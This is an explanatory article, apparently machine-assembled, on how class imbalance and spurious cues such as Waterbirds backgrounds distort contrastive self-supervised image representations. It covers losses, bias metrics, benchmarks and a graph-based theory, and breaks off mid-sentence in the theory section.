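# How class imbalance and spurious correlations in training data distort contrastive self-supervised representations

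## Contrastive learning and two kinds of biased data

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains a neural network on images, text or other data without human labels. The network, called an encoder, turns each example into a vector called a representation, or embedding. Training makes the representations of two altered copies of the same example more similar and those of different examples less similar. Engineers then reuse the encoder, most often by training a small classifier on its output, which takes far fewer labels than training a whole network.

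Because no labels guide the encoder, its representations depend heavily on the make-up of the training data, and two faults in that data can distort them. When some classes are much rarer than others, the encoder may give a rare class almost the same representations as a common class that looks like it. An irrelevant feature, such as a background, may also appear with a class so often that the encoder groups images by background more than by object.

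### How training works

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the simplest form of the procedure. SimCLR draws a random batch of N images, makes two copies of each, and randomly alters every copy by cropping and enlarging a patch, distorting the colours and blurring the result. These alterations are called augmentations. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form a negative pair. The encoder outputs a representation of each copy, and a small network called the projection head compresses it to a vector of 128 numbers. The loss applies to these compressed vectors. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

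SimCLR compares vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The usual loss on these similarities is InfoNCE, which Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named. In the notation of cosine similarity, the loss for one copy, the anchor, is

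$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here z is the anchor's vector, z⁺ is the vector of the other copy of the same image, and z₁⁻ to z_K⁻ are the vectors of the K negatives. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes high similarities from low ones, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction can be read as the probability that a classifier gives to the right partner among K + 1 candidates. Training minimises the average loss over all anchors. SimCLR takes each anchor's 2(N − 1) negatives from the same batch of N images, so a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 negatives per anchor.

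Van den Oord and his co-authors also showed that minimising InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. This encouraged people to use the loss to estimate mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that the loss is not a valid estimator. Their corrected version estimated mutual information accurately but did not produce better representations. They instead attribute the success of contrastive learning to density ratios, which measure how much more probable an example is given its partner than in the dataset as a whole. The second probability depends directly on what the dataset contains.

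### The loss worked by hand

For example, the anchor is a crop of a car photograph, its partner is another crop of the same photograph, and the two negatives are a truck and a frog. A half-trained encoder might give the anchor a similarity of 0.8 with its partner, 0.6 with the truck and 0.1 with the frog. If τ is 0.5, dividing by τ gives 1.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22, which add up to 9.49, so the loss is −log(4.95/9.49), or 0.65.

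If training turns the truck's vector away until its similarity is 0.2, the truck's exponential drops to 1.49 and the loss drops to 0.44. Including negatives in the sum makes constant output a poor solution. An encoder that output the same vector for every input would make the three terms equal, and the loss would be log 3, about 1.10.

The gradient pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's exponential term in the loss. The push away from the truck is therefore 2.7 times as strong as the push away from the frog at τ = 0.5, and about 150 times as strong at τ = 0.1. Most of the push separates examples that the encoder still maps close together, but only if the batch includes them.

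### Three families of methods

SimCLR and MoCo are the two prominent methods that use negative pairs. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches and uses them as negatives, so the number of negatives does not depend on the batch size. A second encoder produces the queued vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights (by default, 0.999 of the old average plus 0.001 of the first encoder's current weights), which keeps vectors from different batches comparable.

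Positive-only methods don't use negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every input the same output and every positive pair is therefore perfectly similar. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which passes one copy through an additional small network, the predictor, and trains the output to match the other copy's vector. A stop-gradient treats that other vector as a fixed target at each step. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum and accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 image classes, fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) proposed BYOL, in which the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the network.

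DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), also has a slowly updated "teacher". Teacher and student each output a probability distribution, and the student learns to match the teacher's. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centering adjusts for its running average so that no single dimension dominates, and sharpening keeps the distribution from going flat. DINOv2 later replaced this centering with the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Chen and He describe the same procedure, used in an earlier clustering method, as a way to enforce a balanced partition of each batch. Spreading the outputs evenly makes sense for balanced data but may fit less well when a few classes dominate.

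Strictly speaking, positive-only methods are not contrastive, because they do not lower the similarity of negative pairs, but the literature uses the term more loosely. For example, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) count SimSiam among contrastive methods in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*.

The third family is image–text methods, of which CLIP is the standard example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In a batch of N image–caption pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, which number over a billion per step at CLIP's batch size of 32,768. CLIP's positive pair is an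 image and its caption, whereas SimCLR's is two copies of one image, and CLIP's only augmentation is a random crop. The captions also provide a kind of supervision that the other two families lack. Training encourages CLIP to use anything in an image that helps predict what people wrote about it, including stereotyped associations.

### Rare classes and misleading cues

Class imbalance means that classes have very different numbers of training examples. Maity and colleagues created it in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, by keeping only 1% of the car images. This left 50 cars beside 5,000 trucks, for an imbalance ratio (the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest) of 100. They then trained SimCLR and SimSiam on the reduced set. This training placed cars closer to trucks in the representation than balanced training did.

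Some papers report the inverse ratio. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.0025 for its most skewed version of ImageNet, which corresponds to 400. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) still treats a ratio of 100 as a problem worth solving, and uses it to show that SimCLR has difficulty with such data.

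Experimenters set the imbalance ratio themselves, but in data from the internet it may be unknown. Counting the classes requires labels, which self-supervised training was meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues point out that curating a balanced dataset therefore defeats the purpose. ImageNet's classes are nearly even because people sorted the images, whereas the set of about 940 million Instagram pictures on which He and colleagues also trained MoCo has a long tail of rare categories. Radford and colleagues partly balanced the data for CLIP by accepting at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 search queries. This evens out the words in the captions, though not necessarily what the pictures show.

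Balance also depends on which classes the task uses. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, but six are animals and four are vehicles, so its imbalance ratio is 1.5 when the task is to tell animals from vehicles. An unlabelled dataset may be balanced for one later task and badly skewed for another.

A core feature defines a class, while a spurious cue accompanies the class in the training data without defining it. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The bird's body is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), cue and class agree for 95% of the training images in each class,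 and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the 2019 experiments, an ordinary supervised classifier averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. For a habitat classifier, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one. An encoder trained without labels receives no information about which features are core and which are spurious.

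Class imbalance and spurious correlations often occur in the same dataset. If the 56 images of waterbirds over land are 5% of the waterbirds, the Waterbirds dataset has about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds, an imbalance ratio of a little over 3. Both problems could contribute to a poor result on waterbirds over land.

### Where the bias enters the loss

Class imbalance affects contrastive learning through sampling, because randomly drawn batches contain each class, on average, in proportion to its frequency in the data. The same holds for MoCo's queue, which *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) treats as equivalent to random draws from the data. If 50 of 45,050 images show cars, a batch of 256 contains 0.28 cars on average, and about three in four batches contain none. The expected number of car-truck pairs per batch falls from about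 650 in balanced data to about 8.

When a car does appear in a batch, it is still contrasted with about 28 trucks, so its loss term has plenty of negatives. But cars supply only about 0.1% of the anchors, so an encoder that represents them badly barely raises the average loss. Rare classes also have little weight in positive-only methods, since frequent classes supply most of the positive pairs.

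Spurious cues affect contrastive learning differently, because the network can use any feature that survives augmentation and differs between images to match views of the same image. Chen and colleagues observed in 2020 that crops of one photograph mostly share a colour distribution, while different photographs mostly do not, so a network can match crops by colour histogram when cropping is the only augmentation. SimCLR uses colour distortion to prevent this.

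Grill and colleagues measured how removing colour distortion affects the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet. SimCLR lost 22.2 percentage points, and BYOL, which uses only positive pairs, lost 9.1. With random crops as the only augmentation, SimCLR fell from 67.9% to 40.3% and BYOL from 72.5% to 59.4%. The paper's explanation is that colour histograms alone nearly solve SimCLR's task, whereas BYOL still gains from keeping whatever else its target network represents.

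Two crops of a Waterbirds picture with a water background will usually both contain some water, and colour distortion does not remove it. By the figures above, about 74% of all training images have a land background, so for an anchor on water, the background alone rules out roughly three quarters of randomly drawn negatives. This advantage does not come from the link between water and waterbirds, because the loss does not use class labels. The link does reduce how much the bird's shape can add, because the background already separates most waterbirds from most landbirds. It also lets a classifier trained later on the representations get most answers right from the background.

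Augmentation can also create false matches. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, observed that two crops of a room may show a chair and a table, and that training then pulls the representations of chairs and tables together. They compared MoCo v2 encoders trained on whole scenes and on single objects cut from the same scenes. The whole-scene encoder did better on ordinary test photographs, with a mean average precision of 64.39 against 59.6, but worse on test images cropped to one object, with 71.94 against 75.29. This is consistent with the whole-scene encoder relying on surroundings and on objects that tend to occur together. The cut-out objects also contained fewer pixels and less variety, which could explain the first result but probably not the reversal.

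Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, warn that augmenting medical images can suppress subtle but critical core features, so the encoder learns to ignore what a doctor would look for.

### Two meanings of "debiased"

The phrase "debiased contrastive learning" usually refers to correcting for false negatives, rather than for class imbalance or spurious correlations. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) addresses these false negatives, which are negatives that happen to share the anchor's class. In balanced CIFAR-10, one random negative in ten is false, so with a batch of 256 images, SimCLR pushes each car away from about 50 views of other cars.

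The correction needs no labels. Write π for the probability that a random example shares the anchor's class. The average exponential over random draws is then π times the same-class average plus 1 − π times the different-class average. To recover the different-class average, the method estimates the same-class average from further copies of the anchor, subtracts π times that estimate, and divides the rest by 1 − π. In the worked example, with π = 0.1, the negatives' total drops from 4.54 to 3.95 and the loss from 0.65 to 0.59. On STL10, another image benchmark, the correction improved SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26%.

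In other work, "debiased" describes a model that depends less on a spurious cue or treats small groups better. The 2020 method was not designed for either purpose, and its theory assumes classes of equal size. It uses one value of π for every anchor, but in the car-and-truck dataset, 0.1 would be about right for trucks and about 90 times too large for cars. Chuang and colleagues also report gains on imperfectly balanced data, but they caution that their method may suffer from the same biases as standard contrastive learning, including worse performance for smaller classes.

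The correction could even increase reliance on spurious cues. Removing all other waterbirds from the negatives for an image of a waterbird on water leaves only landbirds, 95% of which stand on land. The background then distinguishes the image from 95% of its negatives, up from 74%.

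## How the distortion is measured

An encoder can place cars closer to trucks while a classifier trained on its representations still tells the two apart perfectly. Researchers therefore measure distances between classes as well as classifier accuracy, mostly on benchmarks with a known amount of bias.

### Similarity within and between classes

Write f for the encoder and n_a for the number of images of class a. Intra-class similarity is the average cosine similarity between two different images of that class:

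$$S(a)=\frac{1}{n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_{a,i}),f(x_{a,j})\big)$$

Inter-class similarity is the average over all pairs with one image from class a and one from class b:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_{a,i}),f(x_{b,j})\big)$$

For example, suppose an encoder outputs unit vectors in a plane. After training on balanced data, the two images of class A lie at 0° and 20°, and the two images of class B lie at 90° and 110°. Intra-class similarity is cos 20°, or 0.94, for both classes. The four similarities between the classes are 0, −0.34, 0.34 and 0, so inter-class similarity, which is their mean, is 0.

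Biased training instead puts class B's two images at 45° and 65°. They are still 20° apart, so intra-class similarity stays at 0.94. The similarities between the classes are now 0.71, 0.42, 0.91 and 0.71, averaging 0.69.

A linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both still score 100% on these four images. A line through the origin at 32.5° separates the classes, and each image is closer to the other image in its class (20°) than to any image of the other class (at least 25°). But the gap between the classes has shrunk from 70° to 25°, which leaves less room for unusual images. If the boundary is halfway across the gap, a new image of class A at 35° is on the correct side before the move and on the wrong side after it.

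Averaging similarity over all pairs of classes can hide a large change in one pair. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so if one pair's similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.75 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.01. For a rare class, similarity to the class that looks most like it is more informative than the overall average.

### Why a balanced reference model is needed

Cars and trucks look alike, so any reasonable encoder will place them fairly close together. A similarity of 0.69 between them could result from class imbalance or from their appearance. Encoders also differ in how widely they spread all their representations, so the same value can mean different things in two models.

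In their 2023 study, Maity and colleagues handled this by training a second encoder on balanced data. They defined the distance between two classes as one minus their inter-class similarity, and divided the distance under biased training by the distance under balanced training:

$$\mathrm{RH}(a,b;k)=\frac{D(a,b;f_k)}{D(a,b;f_{\mathrm{bal}})},\qquad D(a,b;f)=1-S(a,b)$$

Here f_k is the encoder trained with class k made rare, f_bal is the balanced encoder, and S is computed with the same encoder as D. A representation-harm ratio below 1 means the two classes are closer together than after balanced training. In the worked example, the distance falls from 1 to 0.31, so the ratio is 0.31. The lowest ratio Maity and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 0.78, for cars and trucks when cars were rare.

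The ratio can also fall because the encoder has moved all classes closer together. If cars moved 20% closer to both trucks and frogs, the cause would probably be this general contraction, so the ratio for one pair is easier to interpret alongside the ratios for other pairs. Training runs on the same data also differ by chance, which is why Maity and colleagues repeated their training ten times.

A balanced reference requires labels and a second training run, and outsiders usually can't retrain a released model such as CLIP. For online biographies, where they had only one encoder, Maity and colleagues used a comparison within that encoder instead:

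$$\mathrm{GRH}(l,m)=\frac{D(l_g,m_g)}{D(l_g,l_{g'})}$$

In this formula, l and m are occupations, g is the gender that is under-represented in occupation l, and g′ is the other gender. For surgeons and dentists, a value below 1 means female surgeons are closer to female dentists than to male surgeons. This is a warning sign of stereotyping, but measuring how much of the effect comes from the shortage of female surgeons requires a balanced encoder.

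### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on frozen representations. It tests whether flat boundaries can separate the classes. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder's weights. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) notes that fine-tuning lets the representations adapt to the new task. A fine-tuned network may therefore recover a distinction that the original representations had blurred.

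The probe can introduce its own bias if cue and class are also correlated in its training images. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed images from the larger groups until cue and class were no longer correlated, then trained the probe on the remaining images.

The probe's settings affect the measured distortion. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, adding a penalty on the probe's weights raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.1% to 77.5% with the same encoding method. A difference of several points between two papers may therefore come from their probes.

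A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to train. It finds the k labelled images whose representations are closest to that of a test image and takes a vote among their labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) follows a common protocol of measuring closeness by cosine similarity and reporting the better of the results for k = 10 and k = 20. Voting can put rare classes at a disadvantage, because a class with only five labelled images can get at most five votes when k = 20.

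Linear and nearest-neighbour accuracy can differ. If class B in the worked example moves further, to 25° and 45°, a line at 22.5° still separates the classes. But the images at 20° and 25° become each other's nearest neighbours, so nearest-neighbour accuracy drops to 50% while linear accuracy stays at 100%.

Nearest neighbours can also beat linear probes, as in *DINO-MX* (2025), where they did so by 10–25% on two sets of medical images. The paper attributes this gap to non-linear structure in the representations, but a poorly tuned probe could produce a similar one. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, the two methods gave largely the same results about which training data produced better encoders.

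### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of examples for which the classifier ranks the true class first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five highest-ranked classes.

Top-5 accuracy can hide the confusion that class imbalance causes. Suppose a probe always ranks car and truck as its first two choices for a picture of either, in random order. Its top-1 accuracy on these classes is about 50%, but its top-5 accuracy is 100%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so random guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 50%.

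Top-1 and top-5 error also differ widely on datasets with thousands of classes. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a supervised network trained on photographs of 8,142 species with an imbalance ratio of 500. The network had a top-1 error of 42.9% and a top-5 error of 21.3%, so for about half of the images it got wrong, the right species was among its next four choices.

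Top-1 accuracy penalizes mistaking a car for a truck as much as mistaking it for a frog. A confusion matrix, a table of how often each class is mistaken for each other class, shows which errors have increased.

### The gap between frequent and rare classes

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare classes, so studies of imbalance also report accuracy separately for frequent and rare classes. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, defines "head" classes as those with more than 100 training images and "tail" classes as those with at most 20. Ordinary supervised training on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 gave 66.7% accuracy on head classes and 10.8% on tail classes, a gap of 55.9 percentage points that the overall average of 39.7% does not show.

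But the gap can also narrow when both head and tail accuracy fall. When Yuan drew training images equally from all classes, head accuracy fell to 57.7% and tail accuracy to 9.2%, which narrowed the gap to 48.5 points. Yuan attributes the lower accuracy to overfitting, since the network repeatedly saw the same five images of the rarest class.

The groups also change with the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 10, about 70 of the 100 classes count as head classes and none as tail classes. At a ratio of 100, only 35 count as head classes. Head accuracy is therefore averaged over different classes at the two ratios, and it may rise simply because the classes with fewer images have left the group.

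### Worst-group accuracy

For spurious cues, the groups are combinations of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy, as *SAGE* (2026) defines it, is the lowest test accuracy across these groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_{(y,a)}\ \mathrm{accuracy}(y,a)$$

where y is the class and a is the value of the cue. This measure reacts more strongly to a cue than the average does. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied how often background and class agree in Waterbirds. As agreement rose from 70% to 100%, the mean accuracy of an ordinary supervised network fell from 93.1% to 66.8%, while its worst-group accuracy fell from 84.4% to 30.3%.

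Worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret without average accuracy, because an encoder that represents everything badly will score low on its worst group even if it does not rely on the cue. On Waterbirds, the SimSiam encoder that Hamidieh and colleagues trained from scratch scored 48.3% on its worst group, and a supervised encoder scored 41.1%. This difference is weak evidence that SimSiam was more robust, because its average accuracy was only 50.7%, about what guessing between two classes would give, against 67.9% for the supervised encoder.

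The worst group is also often small, which makes its measured accuracy uncertain. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) counts 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set and 642 in the test set. If the true accuracy is 75%, the standard error is about 3.8 points with 133 images and 1.7 points with 642. Researchers who choose the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy are therefore partly selecting for luck. They also need to know the cue in advance to form the groups.

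### Effective rank

Effective rank requires no labels. It estimates how many independent directions the representations use, so a low value is a sign of collapse. To calculate it, place N representations in the rows of a matrix and find the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the data extends in each of its main directions. Then divide each singular value by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy:

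$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. According to *IConE* (2026), effective rank ranges from 1, when the representations collapse completely to a single direction, to the smaller of N and the number of dimensions.

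*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) tested whether effective rank predicts linear-probe accuracy, using 110 models, five training methods and 11 datasets. Within one method, a higher rank usually went with better accuracy. The paper describes a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advises using rank only to compare runs of the same method.

Some label-free metrics calculate rank from the output of the projection head, whereas a probe uses the output of the encoder. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) lists this as a practical limitation and notes that different metrics tend to favour different geometries.

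Effective rank ignores classes, which is its main weakness for biased data. In the worked example, it falls from 2.00 to 1.86 when class B approaches class A. But if the four vectors stay at 0°, 20°, 90° and 110° and the labels alternate, with class A at 0° and 90°, the rank is still 2.00. No straight line can then separate the classes, and every image's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class.

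A rare class also hardly affects the rank. In the car-and-truck dataset, the encoder could give all 50 cars the representations of trucks and barely change the singular values.

### Measuring neighbourhoods

Other common metrics come from the two aims of contrastive learning. Sample alignment distance is the average distance between the two copies in a positive pair, and class alignment distance is the average distance between images of the same class. Lower is better for both. Uniformity measures how evenly the representations spread over the sphere of unit vectors. It is the logarithm of the average of exp(−d²) over all pairs, where d is the distance between the two vectors. A value near 0 means the representations are all close together.

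The two distances are flawed because collapse also brings them close to zero. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) found this in supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which uses labels to treat all images of the same class in a batch as positives. They trained SupCon on pairs of classes from a set of nature photographs, with one class making up 50%, 5% or 1% of the images and the total number of images held constant.

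For oaks and flowering plants, linear-probe accuracy on a balanced test set was 93.7% after training on balanced data. It fell to 56.2% when the smaller class made up 5% of the training data and to 54.4% when it made up 1%. Both alignment distances stayed close to zero throughout, which would normally indicate good representations.

Mildenberger and colleagues proposed two metrics that compare distances within a pair or class with distances to other images. Sample alignment accuracy is the share of positive pairs whose two copies are closer to each other than to any other image:

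$$\mathrm{SAA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\Big[\lVert f(\tilde x)-f(\tilde x^{+})\rVert<\min_{\tilde x^{-}}\lVert f(\tilde x)-f(\tilde x^{-})\rVert\Big]$$

Here x̃ and x̃⁺ are the two copies of image x, x̃⁻ is any copy of a different image, and the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Class alignment consistency measures how pure the neighbourhoods are. For each copy, it takes the closest 5% of all copies and calculates what share belong to the same class:

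$$\mathrm{CAC}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\tilde x}\frac{1}{|W_{\tilde x}|}\sum_{\tilde x'\in W_{\tilde x}}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{same class}\big]$$

where W is the neighbourhood and 2N is the number of copies. On the imbalanced plant data, sample alignment accuracy was 0, so the encoder could no longer match two copies of the same photograph. Class alignment consistency was close to 50%, meaning that the two classes were almost evenly mixed within neighbourhoods.

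The second metric requires balanced test data. Complete mixing of two equally sized classes gives 50%, but if one class made up 99% of the test images, complete mixing would give about 98%, a score that looks like near-perfect separation.

Across all datasets and training methods in the study, the older metrics had almost no correlation with linear-probe accuracy, while class alignment consistency had an R² of 0.69. Within single datasets, the average R² was between 0.15 and 0.3 for the older metrics, and 0.45 and 0.65 for the new ones. Class alignment consistency does not detect the early stage of the problem, when two classes approach each other without mixing. When class B moves to 45° and 65° in the worked example, all nearest neighbours still have the right class, and only inter-class similarity changes.

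The collapse itself may not occur in self-supervised learning. Mildenberger and colleagues trace it to the number of positives per image. They prove that an upper bound on the gradient for an image shrinks as its number of positives grows, so learning stalls when most of a batch belongs to one class. Self-supervised methods use one positive per image regardless of class imbalance.

One of the proposed repairs supports this explanation. It keeps SupCon for the rare class but uses the ordinary self-supervised loss for the common one. When the rare class made up 1% of the data, this repair raised accuracy on the plants from 54.4% to 85.4%. A second repair, which pulls each class towards its own fixed point on the sphere, reached 83.4%.

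### Benchmarks for rare classes

Most benchmarks take a familiar dataset and change one property, the bias factor, which is either the imbalance ratio or the share of images in which the spurious cue matches the class.

| Benchmark | Task | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 kinds of object | Imbalance ratio, usually 10 to 200 | Largest class (5,000 images); balanced test set |
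| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 kinds of object | Imbalance ratio, usually 10 to 200 | Largest class (500 images); balanced test set |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 kinds of object | Nothing: the ratio is 256 | Balanced test set |
| BiasedMNIST | Handwritten digits | Agreement between background colour and digit, 90% to 99.99% | Shapes of the digits |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Usually nothing: agreement is 95% | Each test class split evenly between backgrounds |
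| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Usually nothing: 6% of blond celebrities are men | Real photographs |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Usually nothing: indoor or outdoor setting is the cue | Real photographs |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | Colour of lines drawn on the image | Underlying photographs |

"LT" stands for long-tailed, which describes data with a few large classes and many small ones. Cui and colleagues created long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by removing training images so that class sizes decline exponentially. With K classes and an imbalance ratio of ρ, the size of class k is

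$$n_k=n_1\,\rho^{-(k-1)/(K-1)}$$

where n₁ is the size of the largest class. At a ratio of 100, CIFAR-100-LT therefore has 500 images of its first class and five of its last.

Because the largest class stays the same size, the dataset shrinks as the imbalance ratio grows. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, but according to Yuan, its long-tailed versions have 19,572 at a ratio of 10, 12,607 at 50 and 10,847 at 100. *Improving Tail-Class Representation with Centroid Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a similar decline for CIFAR-10-LT, from about 20,000 to 14,000 to 12,000. If an encoder does worse at a higher ratio, the cause may be the imbalance, the smaller dataset, or both.

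A fair comparison needs a balanced dataset of the same total size, which for CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100 would have about 108 images per class. Mildenberger and colleagues held the total constant, but the common class then grows as the rare one shrinks. Maity and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class to 1% of its original size, which removed only about 10% of the dataset. They also made each class rare in turn. The exponential formula instead assigns class sizes by position in the list, so the same classes are always rare and may also happen to be the hard ones.

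*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class. It has about 116,000 images, 9% of the full training set, so comparing an encoder trained on it with one trained on all of ImageNet can't separate the effect of imbalance from that of dataset size. It also has only one imbalance ratio, so it can't be used to measure how the distortion grows with imbalance.

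### Benchmarks for spurious cues

BiasedMNIST gives experimenters the finest control over the strength of a cue, which they set by choosing how often the background colour matches the digit in training images. At 99.97% agreement, only about three in 10,000 images do not match. The level of agreement strongly affects results. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (Deng and Yang, 2025) reports an ordinary network's unbiased accuracy, a measure that does not reward use of the colour. It fell from 98.2% at 90% agreement to 11.8% at 99.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

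When the spurious cue is colour, results also depend on the augmentations. Deng and Yang randomly distorted the colours of most training images, which can weaken the cue. Hamidieh and colleagues trained SimSiam without colour distortion, so the model could still use colour to match positive pairs in their digit images and in Spurious CIFAR-10. Results from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

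Like Waterbirds, CelebA combines a spurious cue, in this case gender, with class imbalance. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), its training set is 44% non-blond women, 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men. Non-blond celebrities outnumber blond ones by almost six to one. Gender is mainly predictive for men, since only about 2% of them are blond, compared with about a quarter of women. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) reports that ordinary supervised models do poorly on blond men, which could be because they are men, because blond hair is less common, or because the group is so small.

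To separate the two problems, researchers need additional versions of these datasets in which they change only the class sizes or only the cue.

These benchmarks are still in use. *SAGE* (2026), for example, evaluated its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) examined eight such datasets and added two as checks. Citybirds replaces the backgrounds in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes, so it should be as valid a test as the original. In the other, the task is to tell animals from plants, and the supposed spurious cue is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe. The continent is hard to infer from the picture, so low worst-group accuracy on this dataset would need an explanation other than a spurious cue.

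## What theory says about rare classes

A benchmark can show that representations of cars moved closer to those of trucks after cars became rare in the training data, but not why. A mathematical analysis can isolate one cause by holding everything else fixed. Such an analysis has to simplify the data, the encoder or both, so the results below are relevant in practice only to the extent that their assumptions are realistic.

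### A rare group moves towards a similar common one

Maity and colleagues (2023) modelled a dataset as a random graph. Each node is an example, and an edge joins two examples if they are augmentations of the same image or of similar images. For instance, an edge could join a photograph of a car to one of a truck, because a crop of the car's wheel can look much like a crop of the truck's. Every example belongs to a group, such as a class. The share of examples in group k is π_k, and the connectivity α_kl is the probability that an edge joins a given example from group k to a given example from group l. This kind of graph is called a stochastic block model.

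The loss treats joined examples as positive pairs. The analysis leaves out the neural network and assumes that training can place each example anywhere on the unit sphere. The result therefore describes which arrangements of examples give a low loss, regardless of architecture.

The paper's Theorem 3.2 gives the best representations as the number of examples goes to infinity. It assumes that every group has some edges and that each group's average representation converges. All examples in group k then have the same representation, h_k, and these vectors minimise

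$$-\sum_{k}\pi_k\sum_{l}w_{kl}\,\frac{h_k\cdot h_l}{\tau}+\sum_k\pi_k\log\sum_l\pi_l\,e^{h_k\cdot h_l/\tau},\qquad w_{kl}=\frac{\pi_l\,\alpha_{kl}}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\alpha_{kj}}$$

The weight w_kl is the share of group k's attraction that goes to group l, so the weights for each group add up to 1. The first term pulls together groups that share many edges. The second term pushes all groups apart, which spreads them over the sphere.

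The proof shows that with enough examples, each node's edges divide among the groups in almost exactly the proportions w_kl, so the attraction depends only on each group's average representation. By Jensen's inequality, scattering a group's vectors around their average can only raise the second term, so the optimum puts the whole group at one point.

The weights also explain why a rare group moves. For example, suppose there are three groups with a connectivity of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between groups 1 and 2, while group 3 has no edges to the others. The share of group 1's attraction that goes to group 2 is

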